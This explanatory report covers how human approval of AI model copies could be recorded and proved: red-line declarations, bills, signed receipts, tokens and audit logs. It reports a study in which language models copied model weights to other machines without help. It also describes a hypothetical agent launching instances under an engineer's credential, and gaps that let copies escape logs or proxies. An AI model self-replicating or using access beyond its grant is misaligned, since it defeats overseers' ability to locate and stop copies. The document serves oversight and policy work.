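# Recording and proving human authorization of AI copies

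## What has to be proved about an AI copy

Human authorization of AI copies means that a person must approve the copying of an AI model before it happens. A copy can be another stored set of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or another running instance of the model. Researchers and legislators who fear that people could lose control of advanced AI have proposed making such approval a binding rule. They reason that operators can switch off a system that runs in one known place, but stopping one that has spread requires finding every copy.

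Enforcing the rule means telling approved copies from unapproved ones after the fact, even though the two may be identical bit for bit. The difference is whether a named person permitted the copy, at a particular time and on particular terms. An inspector or judge who arrives later can establish this only from records, such as signed approvals, authorization tokens (signed data that software presents to show that it may perform an act), provenance metadata (data attached to a model that describes where it came from) and audit logs (time-ordered records of what happened on a system and under which identity).

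### Weights, checkpoints and instances

A model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 200 gigabytes. Anyone who has the file can run the model. Developers also save the weights at intervals during training, so a single training run can produce dozens of related files, called checkpoints. Engineers can compress a finished model by storing each weight less precisely. At half a byte per weight, the same model takes up about 50 gigabytes and behaves much as before, but its file has almost nothing in common with the original in a byte-by-byte comparison.

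To use a model, a computer loads the weights into the memory of its processors and runs a program that answers requests. The running model is called an instance. One instance of a large model may need several processors or machines, so the number of processes can differ from the number of instances. One stored weights file can supply any number of instances, and stopping them all does not delete the file.

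Engineers rarely start instances by hand. They write a deployment order, a short file that names the model, the number of instances and the machines, and give it to an orchestration system, which is software that starts and restarts programs. The best known is Kubernetes. The system repeatedly compares the number of running instances with the number ordered, and starts or stops instances to make them match. If a machine breaks down, the system automatically starts a replacement elsewhere. If 60 of 200 instances crash in a month and are replaced, the logs will show 260 starts resulting from one human decision. Anyone drafting an approval rule therefore has to choose whether a person approves the order or each start.

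### Where the demand for proof comes from

The best-known version of the rule comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading scientists. Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio, Zhang Ya-Qin and Stuart Russell started the series in October 2023, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The organizers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), lists Turing Award winners Bengio, Yao and Geoffrey Hinton among those who attended the second meeting, held in Beijing in March 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) states that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval ...". The rule covers both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability.

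The signatories asked for human assistance as well as approval, so a person must take some part in the copying, though they left open whether writing a deployment order is enough. The rule is about a system copying itself, so an engineer who copies a weight file does not break it, and neither does ordinary orchestration software that restarts a crashed instance. An operator accused of a breach would therefore want records showing whether an engineer, the orchestration software or the AI system itself made the copy.

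The third point is that no system "should be able to" copy itself. Read literally, this forbids an ability, and evidence of compliance would come from tests of the model. The signatories made developers responsible for showing, through "rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs", that their systems will not cross the line. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from the Venice meeting later in 2024, added that developers must show this to their domestic authorities.

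Tests of a model's ability to copy itself have since become a weaker defense. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a study published in May by the nonprofit Palisade Research, found that language models can copy model weights to other machines without human help. The open-weight models in the test, whose weights anyone can download, copied themselves, while the closed Claude and GPT models copied the weights of Qwen, an open-weight model. A developer whose model has this ability must use controls and records to show that every existing copy was approved. The closed models' results also expose a gap in the Beijing wording. A strong model that installs a weaker one has not copied itself or created a system of similar ability, but it has still put a working AI system on a machine without anyone's approval.

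Later proposals keep the idea of authorization but apply it to something different. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), which the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society manage, gives one example of a possible ban, on developing and deploying systems that can replicate "without explicit human authorization". The organizers don't endorse any particular red line, and they leave definitions to scientists and diplomats.

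Representative Ted Lieu introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. The bill's definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" covers an AI system that pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, including a system that gains access to its own weights without the developer's or operator's authorization. Such access would count even before any copying took place. A company that learned of such an event would have 15 days to report it. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown, after which the company would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (its automatically collected operating data), and officials would check compliance by audit, inspection or other forensic review. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. The bill does not define authorization, so a company would not know in advance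 what record of it would satisfy the Secretary.

Representative Ro Khanna has planned a bill, the Human Control Over AI Act, that would move approval from the company to the federal government. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, relied on CNBC's report and had not seen the bill's text. By that account, a federal agency would license the training and deployment of frontier models, and self-improving models would be illegal until federal safeguards existed and the agency approved the activity. Employees who disabled logging or knowingly deployed an unauthorized system would face criminal penalties. Because of the word "knowingly", an engineer who launched a model after relying on a convincing but false approval would have a defense, so the record of approval would matter to individual staff.

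The most detailed approval procedure is in the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in June. Before the Department of Defense could deploy a high-consequence AI application, an official at or above the level of Under Secretary of Defense or Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have to determine in writing that it met a list of conditions, including logging and record retention good enough to support an investigation. The approval would cover a use of AI, such as support for lethal targeting, so it would not settle how many copies may run.

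The European Union pays closer attention to stored copies. Under the Safety and Security chapter (2025) of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers commit to keeping a secure internal registry of every device and location that holds a model's unreleased weights. They also commit to controlling access to those devices, with alerts when someone copies weights to a machine outside the company's management. An inspector could use the registry to find the files, but not to learn how many instances were running from them. The European Commission describes the chapter as relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) describes the code as voluntary.

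A scientists' declaration, a voluntary code and bills at an early stage give a court little to apply. Existing record-keeping law, such as the logging duties in the EU AI Act, serves broader purposes. The developed law on disputed approvals comes from older fields, especially payment fraud, and the clearest warning about trusting computer records comes from the British Post Office's Horizon prosecutions.

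### The five claims inside "this copy was approved"

An operator who tells an inspector that a person approved a copy is making five claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

- Which copy it is. The operator has to connect the thing the inspector found with the thing the approver had in view. For a stored file this is fairly easy. A running instance is harder to pin down, because it has no fixed form and may vanish before anyone examines it; the operator needs to know which weights it loaded, on which machine, and when.
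- Who approved it. There must be a named person, and that person must have had the power to approve. An entry reading "admin" identifies an account that ten people may share.
- What the approval covered. The terms may fix the model, the number of copies, the place, the duration and the purpose. Many disputes will turn on terms that nobody wrote down, such as whether a replacement for a crashed instance counts against the total.
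- That the approval came before the launch. A signer can type any date into a document, and the approval and the launch may carry times from different clocks. Someone who wants to rely on the order of events needs a time from a source that neither the approver nor the launching software controls.
- That the record is intact and complete. Intact means that nobody has altered an entry, and complete means that no entry is missing.

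Completeness is the hardest to show, because even two hundred genuine approval records can't rule out that an unapproved copy was launched without being logged. An append-only log is built so that later deletion or alteration of an entry leaves a detectable trace, but it doesn't help detect events that were never logged.

### Hashes, signatures and the limits of a valid login

Much of the evidence for these claims comes from two tools. The first is a hash, a short fixed-length value computed from a file, which changes if any part of the file changes. Under the common method SHA-256, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Every SHA-256 hash is 64 characters long, even for a 200-gigabyte weight file, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. If a file's hash matches the one in the approval, an inspector can therefore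 treat the file as identical to the approved one. The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) recommends that developers release hashes of the model components they share so that recipients can check them, according to TechRepublic's *UK Announces 'World-First' Cyber Code of Practice*.

A hash mismatch is much less informative than a match, because the hash of a lightly compressed model differs from the original's as much as the hash of an unrelated file does.

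A digital signature ties a hash to a key. Only the signer's private key can produce the signature, and anyone can check it with the matching public key, which the signer publishes. A small example shows how RSA, an older signature method, works. The approver picks two prime numbers, 3 and 11, publishes their product, 33, together with the number 3, and keeps the number 7 secret. The secret number can be 7 because 3 × 7 = 21, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. Suppose the hash of the approval form, shrunk to fit this example, is 4. The approver raises 4 to the secret power 7, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. A checker raises 16 to the public power 3, which gives 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the hash of the form.

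Suppose someone changes "200 instances" to "203 instances" and the hash of the form becomes 9. The old signature still gives 4, so the check fails. To sign the altered form, the forger would need the private number, 7, and finding it means factoring 33 into its two primes. This is easy for 33, but no known method is practical for a 617-digit product of two secret primes, which is a standard size.

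A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this data. It does not show whether the signer was the named approver or another person or program that had obtained the key, or whether the approver was entitled to approve anything.

The same gap appears whenever a computer accepts a login. Authentication establishes which person or program is making a request, and authorization determines what that person or program may do. A server that receives a valid credential, such as a password or key, has authenticated an account, but whether that account may launch a model requires a separate check. In a loosely run system the server never makes that check, so every account that can log in can launch a model. A server that does check relies on a list of permissions that somebody set up earlier, perhaps for another purpose. Signatories of the EU code's Safety and Security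 chapter commit to explicitly authorizing the people and software that can access unreleased weights, and to reviewing those permissions at least every six months. Between reviews, a permission can keep working after nobody wants it to.

### The case of the 203 instances

A hypothetical case illustrates the five claims. A company's authorized approver signs an approval for 200 instances of one weight file, in one data center, for 30 days. The approval contains the file's hash. During those 30 days, an inspector counts 203 instances. Two of the extras are in the data center, and the third is on a machine elsewhere that the company, or someone using its name, has rented. An inspector who checked only the data center would have counted 202.

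One extra instance is the result of an automatic restart. The orchestration system lost contact with a machine, treated its instance as dead and started a replacement, but the old instance had never stopped. The weights match the approved hash, the place is right, the date is within the 30 days and the approver is known. The number is wrong only if "200" means 200 at any moment. If the approval covered the deployment order and whatever the software did to carry it out, the company may not have committed a breach. The log will show two starts and no stop. Both instances started under the same order, so the log gives no basis for calling either one the surplus copy. Lieu's bill would excuse trivial violations of its own terms that a company corrects within 30 days of discovery, and a similar clause in a rule on copying would probably excuse this extra instance.

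Another extra instance has the right weights in the right building, but an AI agent started it with a valid credential. If the agent used an engineer's credential, the log records the launch under the engineer's name, as if the engineer had decided on it. If the agent had its own account, the company must produce the delegation chain, the sequence of grants by which authority passed from a person to the agent, and show that it included the power to launch instances beyond the 200. The case is more serious under the Beijing rule if the agent runs on the same model, because an AI system has then copied itself. The company might answer that a person issued the credential, but that is a weak form of "explicit" approval, since that person may never have thought about copies. It is also unclear whether Lieu's bill would cover the launch, because the agent asked a server to load the weights and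 may never have had access to the file.

The last extra copy is a compressed version on the rented machine, with no metadata. Its hash matches nothing in the approval, it is outside the approved data center, and no entry connects it with a person or program. The inspector cannot tell from the hash whether it came from the company's model, and would have to compare its weights or behavior with the original's. If whoever made the copy first moved the weights from a managed device to an unmanaged one, a registry like the one in the EU code might have flagged the move, provided its alert worked.

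If the company can show that its log is complete, it can prove that no approval for the compressed version ever existed, and the inspector can treat the copy as unauthorized and look for whoever made it. If the log has gaps, an approval might be among the missing entries, and neither side can prove whether one existed.

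## Signed approval receipts: two draft internet standards

In most companies, a person approves something by clicking a button, and the company stores the click in a database it can edit. Two proposals from 2026 would replace the click with a signed file that outsiders can check. In *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), a person signs an approval for one exact act before an AI agent carries it out. In *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026), the approval covers a range of acts that an agent may carry out over a period.

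Both are Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. A draft expires after six months unless its author renews it, and the IETF asks readers to cite drafts only as "work in progress". The IETF's page for Schrock's draft lists it as an individual document that no part of the organization has taken up. Nelson's *Individual Submission*, a message to an IETF mailing list, describes the other draft the same way. Version 12 of Schrock's draft is dated August 16, 2026, and expires on February 17, 2027. Version 10 of Nelson's is dated June 13, 2026, and expires on December 15, 2026.

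The software for both drafts is at an early stage. Nelson calls the existing implementation an alpha prototype. Schrock has test programs in three languages, but they share one code repository, and an outside programmer's checker has passed only an earlier set of tests. Schrock's main example is a wire transfer, and Nelson's is an agent that reads email and writes to a calendar, so either design needs some adaptation to cover copies of a model.

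### Schrock's receipt, field by field

In Schrock's example, an AI agent proposes a wire transfer of $2.4 million. The software writes the proposal to a short structured file that lists the type of action, target system, amount, currency, recipient's account, proposer and time of the request. It then converts the file to a standard form, so that any two computers with the same content produce the same bytes, and hashes the result.

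The approver then signs a second file, which contains that hash and the terms of the approval:

- The policy reference gives the name of the company's rule on who must approve what, with a hash of the rule's exact text. If the company rewrites the rule and keeps its name, approvals signed under the old text stop counting.
- The one-time number is a random value of at least 128 bits, fresh for each approver. A second random value is common to everyone who approves the same request. The system that carries out the act marks this shared value as used and refuses it the next time. The shared value also stops anyone from combining one person's signature on Monday's request with another's on Tuesday's.
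- The validity window sets when the approval starts and expires. In the wire example it lasts 15 minutes.
- The audience is the address of the system that should accept the approval.
- The approver's identifier says whose signature the software needs, and a further field says how many approvals the policy requires. The proposer can't be one of the approvers, so an AI system that asked for a copy of itself could not approve its own request under its own name.

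Schrock recommends that the signing key stay inside the approver's phone, laptop or security key, which signs only after a fingerprint or PIN check. The approver signs refusals too, so a company can later show that someone said no. After the approval is used, the software adds a record of its use and evidence that the receipt is in an append-only log.

The result is a single file that an inspector can check with no network connection, using public keys obtained beforehand. This helps if the company has shut down its approval service or disputes the inspector's account. But an offline check can't reveal what happened elsewhere. A receipt still passes if the company canceled the approver's key an hour after the act, or if a second, unconnected system accepted the same approval. In the July version, Schrock wrote that an outsider could confirm offline that a human had approved an act "exactly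 once". The August version drops that claim and guarantees single use only among systems that share one record of used approvals. Two data centers that kept separate records and failed to check the audience field could each start 200 copies of an AI on one signature.

### Nelson's receipt

Nelson addresses a different problem. A user gives authority to an operator, the company that runs an AI agent, and the operator turns it into instructions for the agent. If the operator later changes those instructions, the user has no proof of the original terms. Nelson therefore has the user sign a receipt before the agent starts.

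The receipt lists which operations the agent may perform on which resources, such as "read" on "email", and denies everything else. The list cannot contain ordinary prose, because software could not apply a phrase like "manage email" consistently. A separate list of prohibitions overrides anything the operator says afterwards. The receipt also includes a start time, an end time and a hash of the operator's instructions. Before each act, the agent's software hashes the current instructions and stops if the two hashes differ.

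The software must send the receipt to an append-only log and wait for confirmation before the agent acts. The time comes from an independent timestamping service, not the user's clock, so the log shows that the approval existed at a time that neither the signer nor the operator chose. This gives Nelson's design an advantage in establishing the order of events.

An optional field that might serve a rule on copies commits the receipt to the state of the model, but it leaves out the weights. The software joins the model's name, its version, a hash of its standing instructions, a hash of its settings and a hash of the receipt, and hashes the result. A developer who replaced the weight file and kept the name and version number would get the same value. The formula is also circular as written, because the receipt contains this value and the value depends on the receipt's hash. Another optional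 field does cover the model itself, using a measurement from protected hardware, but Nelson's prototype so far uses a software stand-in for that hardware.

Nelson recommends a default that blocks writing, deleting and executing on anything the receipt doesn't expressly allow, but the strings meant to express this block those operations on everything. Nelson's own sample receipt allows the agent to write to a calendar and also prohibits all writing, so a strict checker would refuse the calendar entry. If a company allowed an agent to launch model instances and kept the default, such a checker would refuse every launch. The mistake is easy to fix, but it shows that a signed document can differ from what its signer intended even if nobody has tampered with it.

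### One act or a range of acts

If every start counts as a separate act and copies crash and are replaced 60 times in a month, Schrock's design requires 60 more signatures, some of them in the middle of the night. Schrock warns against this use because people who must approve a steady stream of requests stop reading them. The draft reserves signatures for rare, high-risk acts. A company could instead treat the whole deployment order as one act and state in it that replacements are allowed.

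Nelson's design usually needs no further signatures, because a permission to launch a given model lasts until the receipt expires. But the receipt has no standard way to limit the number of launches. A company can attach extra constraints to a permitted operation, including a limit of 200 launches, but none of the draft's 15 checks would enforce that limit. One optional check raises a risk score when an agent repeats the same kind of act more than ten times in a minute or performs more than 50 acts in a session, and a high enough score makes the software ask for approval. An agent that launched instances slowly could still exceed 200 without reaching that score, so a signer who had 200 instances in mind might have permitted 2,000. Nelson acknowledges that a permission can be broader than the signer intended, and gives the example of a user who allows an agent to write to a calendar without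 meaning to let it delete every event.

Nelson proposes a trial run as a partial remedy. The agent works in a sandbox with made-up data while software records every operation it attempts, and the user then approves a list drawn from that record. This would help an approver notice that a supposedly harmless agent tries to launch models, but it would be less help in deciding how many launches to allow.

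*Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), a companion draft, falls between the two. One approval covers several acts up to a budget, which for copies might be 200 running instances. Schrock points out that a signed permission can't enforce a shared budget by itself when several machines hold it, since each tracks only its own use. The machines need a common record in which they reserve part of the budget before acting. An agent that asked for a 201st instance would then be refused.

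### A specimen receipt for the 200 instances

The company in the case of the 203 instances could have used Schrock's format. In this example, the approver, an employee named Ruth Haddad, and the values are invented. Hashes are shortened to their first eight characters.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Act | Start model instances |
| Weight file | Hash 7be41c09 |
| Number | At most 200 running at once; replacements for failed instances allowed |
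| Place | East data center |
| Run until | October 31, 2026, 09:00 |
| Proposer | Release tool |
| Hash of all the fields above | 5d07a3e1 |
| Policy | Model launches, version 3; hash c2a96f40 |
| Audience | Launch service of the East data center |
| Approver | r-haddad; one approval required |
| Approver's one-time number | 3a6d02f8 |
| Shared random value | 91f3be27 |
| Validity window | October 1, 2026, 08:58:12 to 09:13:12 |
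| Signature | Key r-haddad-2026, at 09:01:40 |
| Use | Value 91f3be27 used at 09:02:05 |
| Log | Entry 5,120, with the log operator's signature |

The receipt has two time limits. The launch service can act on the approval only during the 15-minute validity window, while the 30-day limit on the instances is part of the approved action. If the company had put the 30 days in the validity window, the receipt would have limited when the launch could start but not when the instances had to stop.

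An inspector who has the company's list of approver keys and the log's public key can check the receipt in six steps:

1. Hash the fields that describe the act and compare the result with 5d07a3e1. If someone has changed 200 to 203, the check fails here.
2. Confirm that the terms Haddad signed contain the same hash and the policy's hash, and that the shared random value is the one marked as used.
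3. Check the signature with the public key listed for r-haddad, and confirm that the key was valid when the software issued the request. A forger who had changed both the number and the hash would fail at this step.
4. Confirm that the release tool is not an approver, and that there are as many approvals as the receipt requires.
5. Check the evidence that the receipt is in the log, and the log operator's signature.
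6. Confirm that 09:01:40 and 09:02:05 both fall inside the validity window.

A receipt that passes verification is good evidence of which file was approved. The inspector hashes the weight file on the company's disk and compares the result with 7be41c09. But the receipt doesn't identify any running instance or show that the launch took place.

The inspector learns that a key listed under r-haddad signed the approval. The company's directory of approvers links that key to Ruth Haddad, and the company's policy gives her the power to approve.

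The terms are exact on the points they cover, and they settle the dispute over the first extra instance in the hypothetical case, which started because the software wrongly believed another had died. The old instance was still alive, so 201 were running at once and the company broke its own limit by one. The format only preserved the words. Schrock leaves the description of an act to whoever drafts it, and if the drafter had written only "200 instances", the dispute would have remained open.

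The times in the receipt do not prove the order of events. Anyone who steals Haddad's key can backdate a forged approval, and Schrock says that a checker who needs to rule this out must have an independent witness, such as an earlier log entry. The software logs the specimen receipt only after the launch service has accepted the approval, so the log shows only that the receipt existed by a certain point, which may be after the first instance started. A company could fix this by logging the signed approval before launch, as Nelson requires.

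If all six checks pass, the receipt is intact, but it doesn't prove that the company has produced all its receipts. A missing receipt is informative if the launch service refuses every request without a valid approval, because an instance without a receipt must then have bypassed the service. Schrock distinguishes this arrangement from a weaker one in which launches happen regardless and the receipts only serve later audits. There, a missing receipt may mean only that someone forgot. The compressed copy on the rented machine would have no receipt in either case, because nothing required that machine to request one.

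### Whose key signed

Nelson describes a logged receipt as "non-repudiable evidence" that the holder of the private key authorized its content. The holder might not be the named approver. Schrock's August version does not cover the legal question of whether a signer can disown a signature.

How far a judge could rely on a receipt depends heavily on where the signing key is kept. Schrock sorts keys into three classes. A class A key stays in the approver's own hardware behind a fingerprint or PIN, so a thief who steals the device still can't use the key without one of them. A class B key is a file in the approver's software, and a malicious program on the same computer could probably copy or use it. A class C key is kept by the company running the approval system, which signs for the employee after a login. Schrock says that a class C receipt should count as the company's own assertion. It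 is little better than a database entry, because the company can produce one whenever it needs to.

Even a class A key identifies the signer only if the directory lists the key's owner correctly. A dishonest approval service that couldn't forge Haddad's signature could create its own key and list it under her name. Schrock therefore requires the customer organization to control the directory, or a second party to sign each new entry. That helps when an outside firm runs the approval system. An AI developer that approves its own launches would probably run both the approval system and the directory, and a regulator would then be relying on the developer's word about which keys belong to its staff. A regulator who had received a signed hash of the directory before an investigation could at least tell whether the company added a key after it began.

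### The Bybit theft

Schrock calls a mismatch between what an approver sees and what the approver signs the "gravest risk in this protocol". Thieves exploited such a mismatch at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit on February 21, 2025. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) puts the loss at more than $1.4 billion, including 401,347 units of the currency ether, and calls it the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* puts the loss at about $1.5 billion.

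Bybit's staff were making a routine transfer from an offline wallet to one connected to the internet. They used Safe{Wallet}, an outside company's service that released funds only after several people had signed, at least three in Bybit's case. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* reported interim findings from the security firm Sygnia that the attackers had probably broken into a Safe developer's computer. From there they altered the page that Bybit's signers would see, so that it showed the expected transfer while the transaction the signers approved gave the attackers control of the wallet. The FBI attributed the theft to Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group.

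The right people signed Bybit's transaction with their own keys before it took effect, and the record of what they signed was accurate. An inspector who checked the approval against the five claims would have found little wrong, because the claims concern the data that people signed and the fraud was in what they saw.

The attackers removed their code from Safe's systems two minutes after the transaction, DL News reported, and Sygnia confirmed the change from dated snapshots in public web archives. Because outsiders happened to keep copies of the page, Bybit could show that its signers had been deceived. A developer's internal approval screen would not be in any public archive. If an approver claimed that the screen had shown 200 when the signed file contained 2,000, the file alone would support the company's version.

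In the July version, Schrock claimed that a receipt would make any difference between the displayed act and the executed one provable afterwards. Schrock concedes in the August version that the basic receipt can't reveal a difference between the signed file and what appeared on the screen, and credits Arun Thallapelly, who wrote another draft, with identifying the problem.

### Better keys, better screens and more signers

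Keeping keys in hardware is the usual defense against theft, but it doesn't ensure that signers read what they approve. Bybit's signers had their keys protected this way. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* quotes an expert who said that they approved the transaction without checking its full details on the hardware device.

A second reply concerns the display. Michael Lewellen of the security firm Blockaid told DL News that signers should verify sensitive transactions independently of the website that presents them. Schrock develops the same idea in stages. The signing software must draw the screen from the exact data it will sign, never from a separate description. For valuable transactions, the company must register the screen's layout with the policy so that the signature covers the layout too. Above a threshold the organization sets, the approver must also see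 the main details on a second display the approval service doesn't control. An optional field can hold a hash of the text the software was supposed to show, so that an investigator can compare it with the signed act. A match doesn't prove that a compromised device actually displayed the text.

An approver can easily compare the number of AI copies ("200") and their location ("East data center") on a second display. Nobody recognizes a model from a 64-character hash, so the display has to look up a name for it, such as "support model, September release". Anyone who can edit the list of names can make an unreleased model appear under a familiar name, so the second display needs its own copy of the list, from a source that the launch software can't change.

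Requiring more signers protects well against a thief with one key or a single dishonest employee, but poorly when all the signers rely on the same screen. If each of three signers had an independent even chance of noticing a false transaction, all three would miss it one time in eight. At Bybit the same altered page misled all three, so the second and third signatures added much less protection than independent checks would have. To make a second approval a real safeguard, a company would have the second approver use different software on a different machine. Schrock's rules ensure that the signatures come from different listed approvers, but can't detect one person with two listings, or two people who have agreed to cheat.

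None of these measures shows that an approver thought about the request. Schrock suggests watching for very fast signatures and for approvers who never refuse. In the specimen, Haddad signed three minutes and 28 seconds after the request. If the clocks were right, that was enough time to read it. Schrock also suggests drills, run with approvers' consent, that sometimes show them a screen that doesn't match the act, so that the company can count how many sign anyway. An inspector could ask for those counts along with the receipts. If staff signed most of the mismatched requests, the company would struggle to argue that they had thought about the others they signed.

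## Authorization tokens: the Mandato design for delegated authority

Software requesting a new model instance sends an authorization token with its request, and the launch server refuses if the token is missing, expired or doesn't cover the request. A token can therefore prevent an unapproved copy. An approval receipt can't, because inspectors read it only after the launch. A token by itself is poor evidence of authorization, because servers often keep no copy after checking it, and an inspector then depends on the server's log.

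Schrock's signed approval can do both jobs if the launch service requires one. But it covers a single act, whereas a token usually covers many requests over hours or days. The token's value as a control depends on who holds it and how much of the permission they have already used.

*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) combines a signed permission with a log meant to serve as evidence. The August 2026 design is named after the mandate in Italian civil law, a contract under which one person acts in the name and on behalf of another. Racioppi chose this model so that lawyers and auditors, as well as engineers, could read the result.

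### What a mandate contains

A mandate is a file that a person or organization, the principal, signs to give an AI agent limited powers. In an invented example, Ruth Haddad lets a release agent launch 200 instances, one per request.

| Part of the mandate | Content |
|---|---|
| Principal | Ruth Haddad, with her certificate |
| Agent | Release agent: its public key, a fingerprint of its deployment, its model and version |
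| Tool | Start one instance |
| Limits on each request | Weight file hash equals 7be41c09; site equals East data center |
| Oversight | Automatic |
| Quota | 200 launches |
| Conditions | Only in sessions that the release agent opens; purpose "customer support" |
| Valid | October 1 to October 31, 2026 |
| Delegation | One level, never wider than this mandate |
| Signature | Haddad's |

The limits on each request use a deliberately small rule language. A rule can require a value to equal a specified one, belong to a list, fall within a range or start with certain characters. The oversight setting can also make the agent wait for a person to confirm each launch, or forbid launches while recording every attempt.

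Under a rule on copies, the principal and the quota would need the most care. Racioppi allows the principal to be a company or a role, and a mandate with only a company's seal would not name the human who approved. The quota is a running total, so a launch still counts after the instance stops. If the agent replaces 60 crashed instances in a month, it needs 260 launches. If the orchestration system replaces them without asking the agent, the replacements never reach Mandato and don't count toward the quota.

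### Where the check happens

Many AI agents call outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard from the AI company Anthropic. Mandato is a proxy that relays messages between the agent and the tool servers. The servers accept connections only from the proxy, so the agent can't bypass it.

For each request, the proxy verifies the signatures on the mandate and on any mandates above it, then checks the dates and conditions. It looks for a grant that covers the tool, tests each value in the request and confirms that some quota remains. If a test fails or no mandate exists, the proxy refuses the request. No language model takes part in the decision, so an agent can't get a request approved through persuasion.

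The proxy controls only the requests that pass through it, so it cannot stop an engineer from copying a weight file to a portable drive, which involves no MCP request. If a mandate lets an agent run general commands on a server, the agent might also copy the weights with an ordinary file command that breaks none of the rules. Racioppi places such misuse outside the design's scope. Either route could have produced the compressed copy on the rented machine in the case of the 203 instances.

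The proxy records every decision, including refusals. Each record holds the time, the request, the mandates that applied, the outcome and the result of each test. It also holds a hash computed from its own content and the previous record's hash. If someone alters record 40, its hash changes and no longer matches the one used to compute record 41's hash. The operator could recompute every hash from record 40 onward, so the proxy periodically hashes a batch of records and has an outside service timestamp the result. If the operator later rewrote those records, they would not match the timestamped hash.

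The operator can still remove a record unnoticed until the next timestamp. With hourly timestamps, a company that started an unapproved instance at 10:05 would have until 11:00 to delete the entry and rebuild the chain. Racioppi acknowledges the gap and suggests shorter intervals or a second party's signature.

Mandato also borrows ratification from civil law, which lets a principal approve an act after it happens. The proxy adds the late approval as a new record and leaves the original record in place. Under a rule that requires approval before copying, a company that ratified a launch would give the inspector signed evidence that the approval came too late.

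### European trust services and the state of the software

Racioppi wants Mandato's signatures and timestamps to carry legal weight under eIDAS, the EU's regulation on electronic identification and trust services. It gives special legal standing to signatures, seals and timestamps from "qualified" providers, which national authorities supervise. In the target version, principals would sign mandates with qualified certificates and a qualified provider would timestamp the log, which would then be presumed intact under EU law. Another service would issue sealed extracts of the log for audits and court cases.

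For an AI developer that approves its own launches, the certificates may matter more than the timestamps. A qualified provider checks a person's identity before issuing a certificate, so a regulator would not have to rely on the developer's word alone about whose key signed. Companies can already buy the services needed for signing and timestamping, but the extract service depends on partnership talks.

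Mandato is still under construction, and Racioppi reports no test results. The work so far includes a specification with more than 170 requirements, a database design and 22 use cases. The evaluation plan sets targets that the system could miss:

- For 95% of automatic decisions, the added delay should be at most 5% of the median time a tool takes to run.
- Every request that reaches a tool server should have a log record, even when testers crash parts of the system.

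Racioppi also plans to measure how long an outsider takes to verify a million records and how often people abandon confirmation requests. Until someone runs these tests, only the architecture supports the claim that the log is complete.

### Whoever holds the token

Mandato ties each mandate to an agent's key, but many tokens are not tied to any key. OAuth 2.0 is the common standard that lets a user give one online service access to part of another, as when a calendar application reads an airline booking. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) describes its bearer tokens, which can be used by anyone who has them, without proof that they hold a key. If a launch token of this kind ends up in a log file or an AI agent's working notes, anyone who reads the file can launch instances.

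*OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, sets out a standard way to tie a token to the client that uses it. The issuing server links the token to the client's public key. According to *OAuth 2.0 DPoP-bound Access Tokens*, part of the documentation for the Spring programming framework, the client must then prove with each request that it holds the matching private key. A thief who has only the token fails this check.

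The tie is only as strong as the protection of the private key. An AI agent that can read the key from a disk can send both the key and the token to another machine. If the key stays inside a hardware chip, the agent can use the token on that machine but can't pass it to a copy elsewhere. Neither measure helps if someone gains the power to issue tokens. Forged administrator tokens played a part in the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face.

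A key identifies a program, but an inspector also wants to know which person it acts for. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposed three linked tokens. The first identifies the user, in the format that ordinary website logins already use. The second identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits. The user signs the third, a delegation token, which refers to the other two and includes the agent's permissions, an expiry time and an address for checking whether the user has revoked the token.

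This design would clarify the hypothetical case in which an agent performed a launch with an engineer's credential. The launch server could distinguish the engineer from the agent, log both, and check whether the engineer had granted the power to launch. Few deployed systems work this way. According to *AI Identity* (2026), no widely deployed token format carries a delegation chain that others can verify cryptographically, and companies that use unmodified OAuth for agents tend to let the agent reuse its user's token or hold a permanent key with broad permissions.

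South and colleagues also considered how people would set the permissions. A user could describe them in ordinary language, and a language model could translate the description into exact rules for the user to review before approving. Like Nelson, they judged ordinary language too imprecise to enforce by itself.

### Expiry, revocation and narrowing

Expiry limits how long a stolen token is useful, and revocation cancels a token before it expires. Revocation works only if the server that checks tokens receives the revocation in time. Mandato's proxy refuses requests when its revocation list is older than a set limit, so a network failure stops launches instead of letting canceled mandates through.

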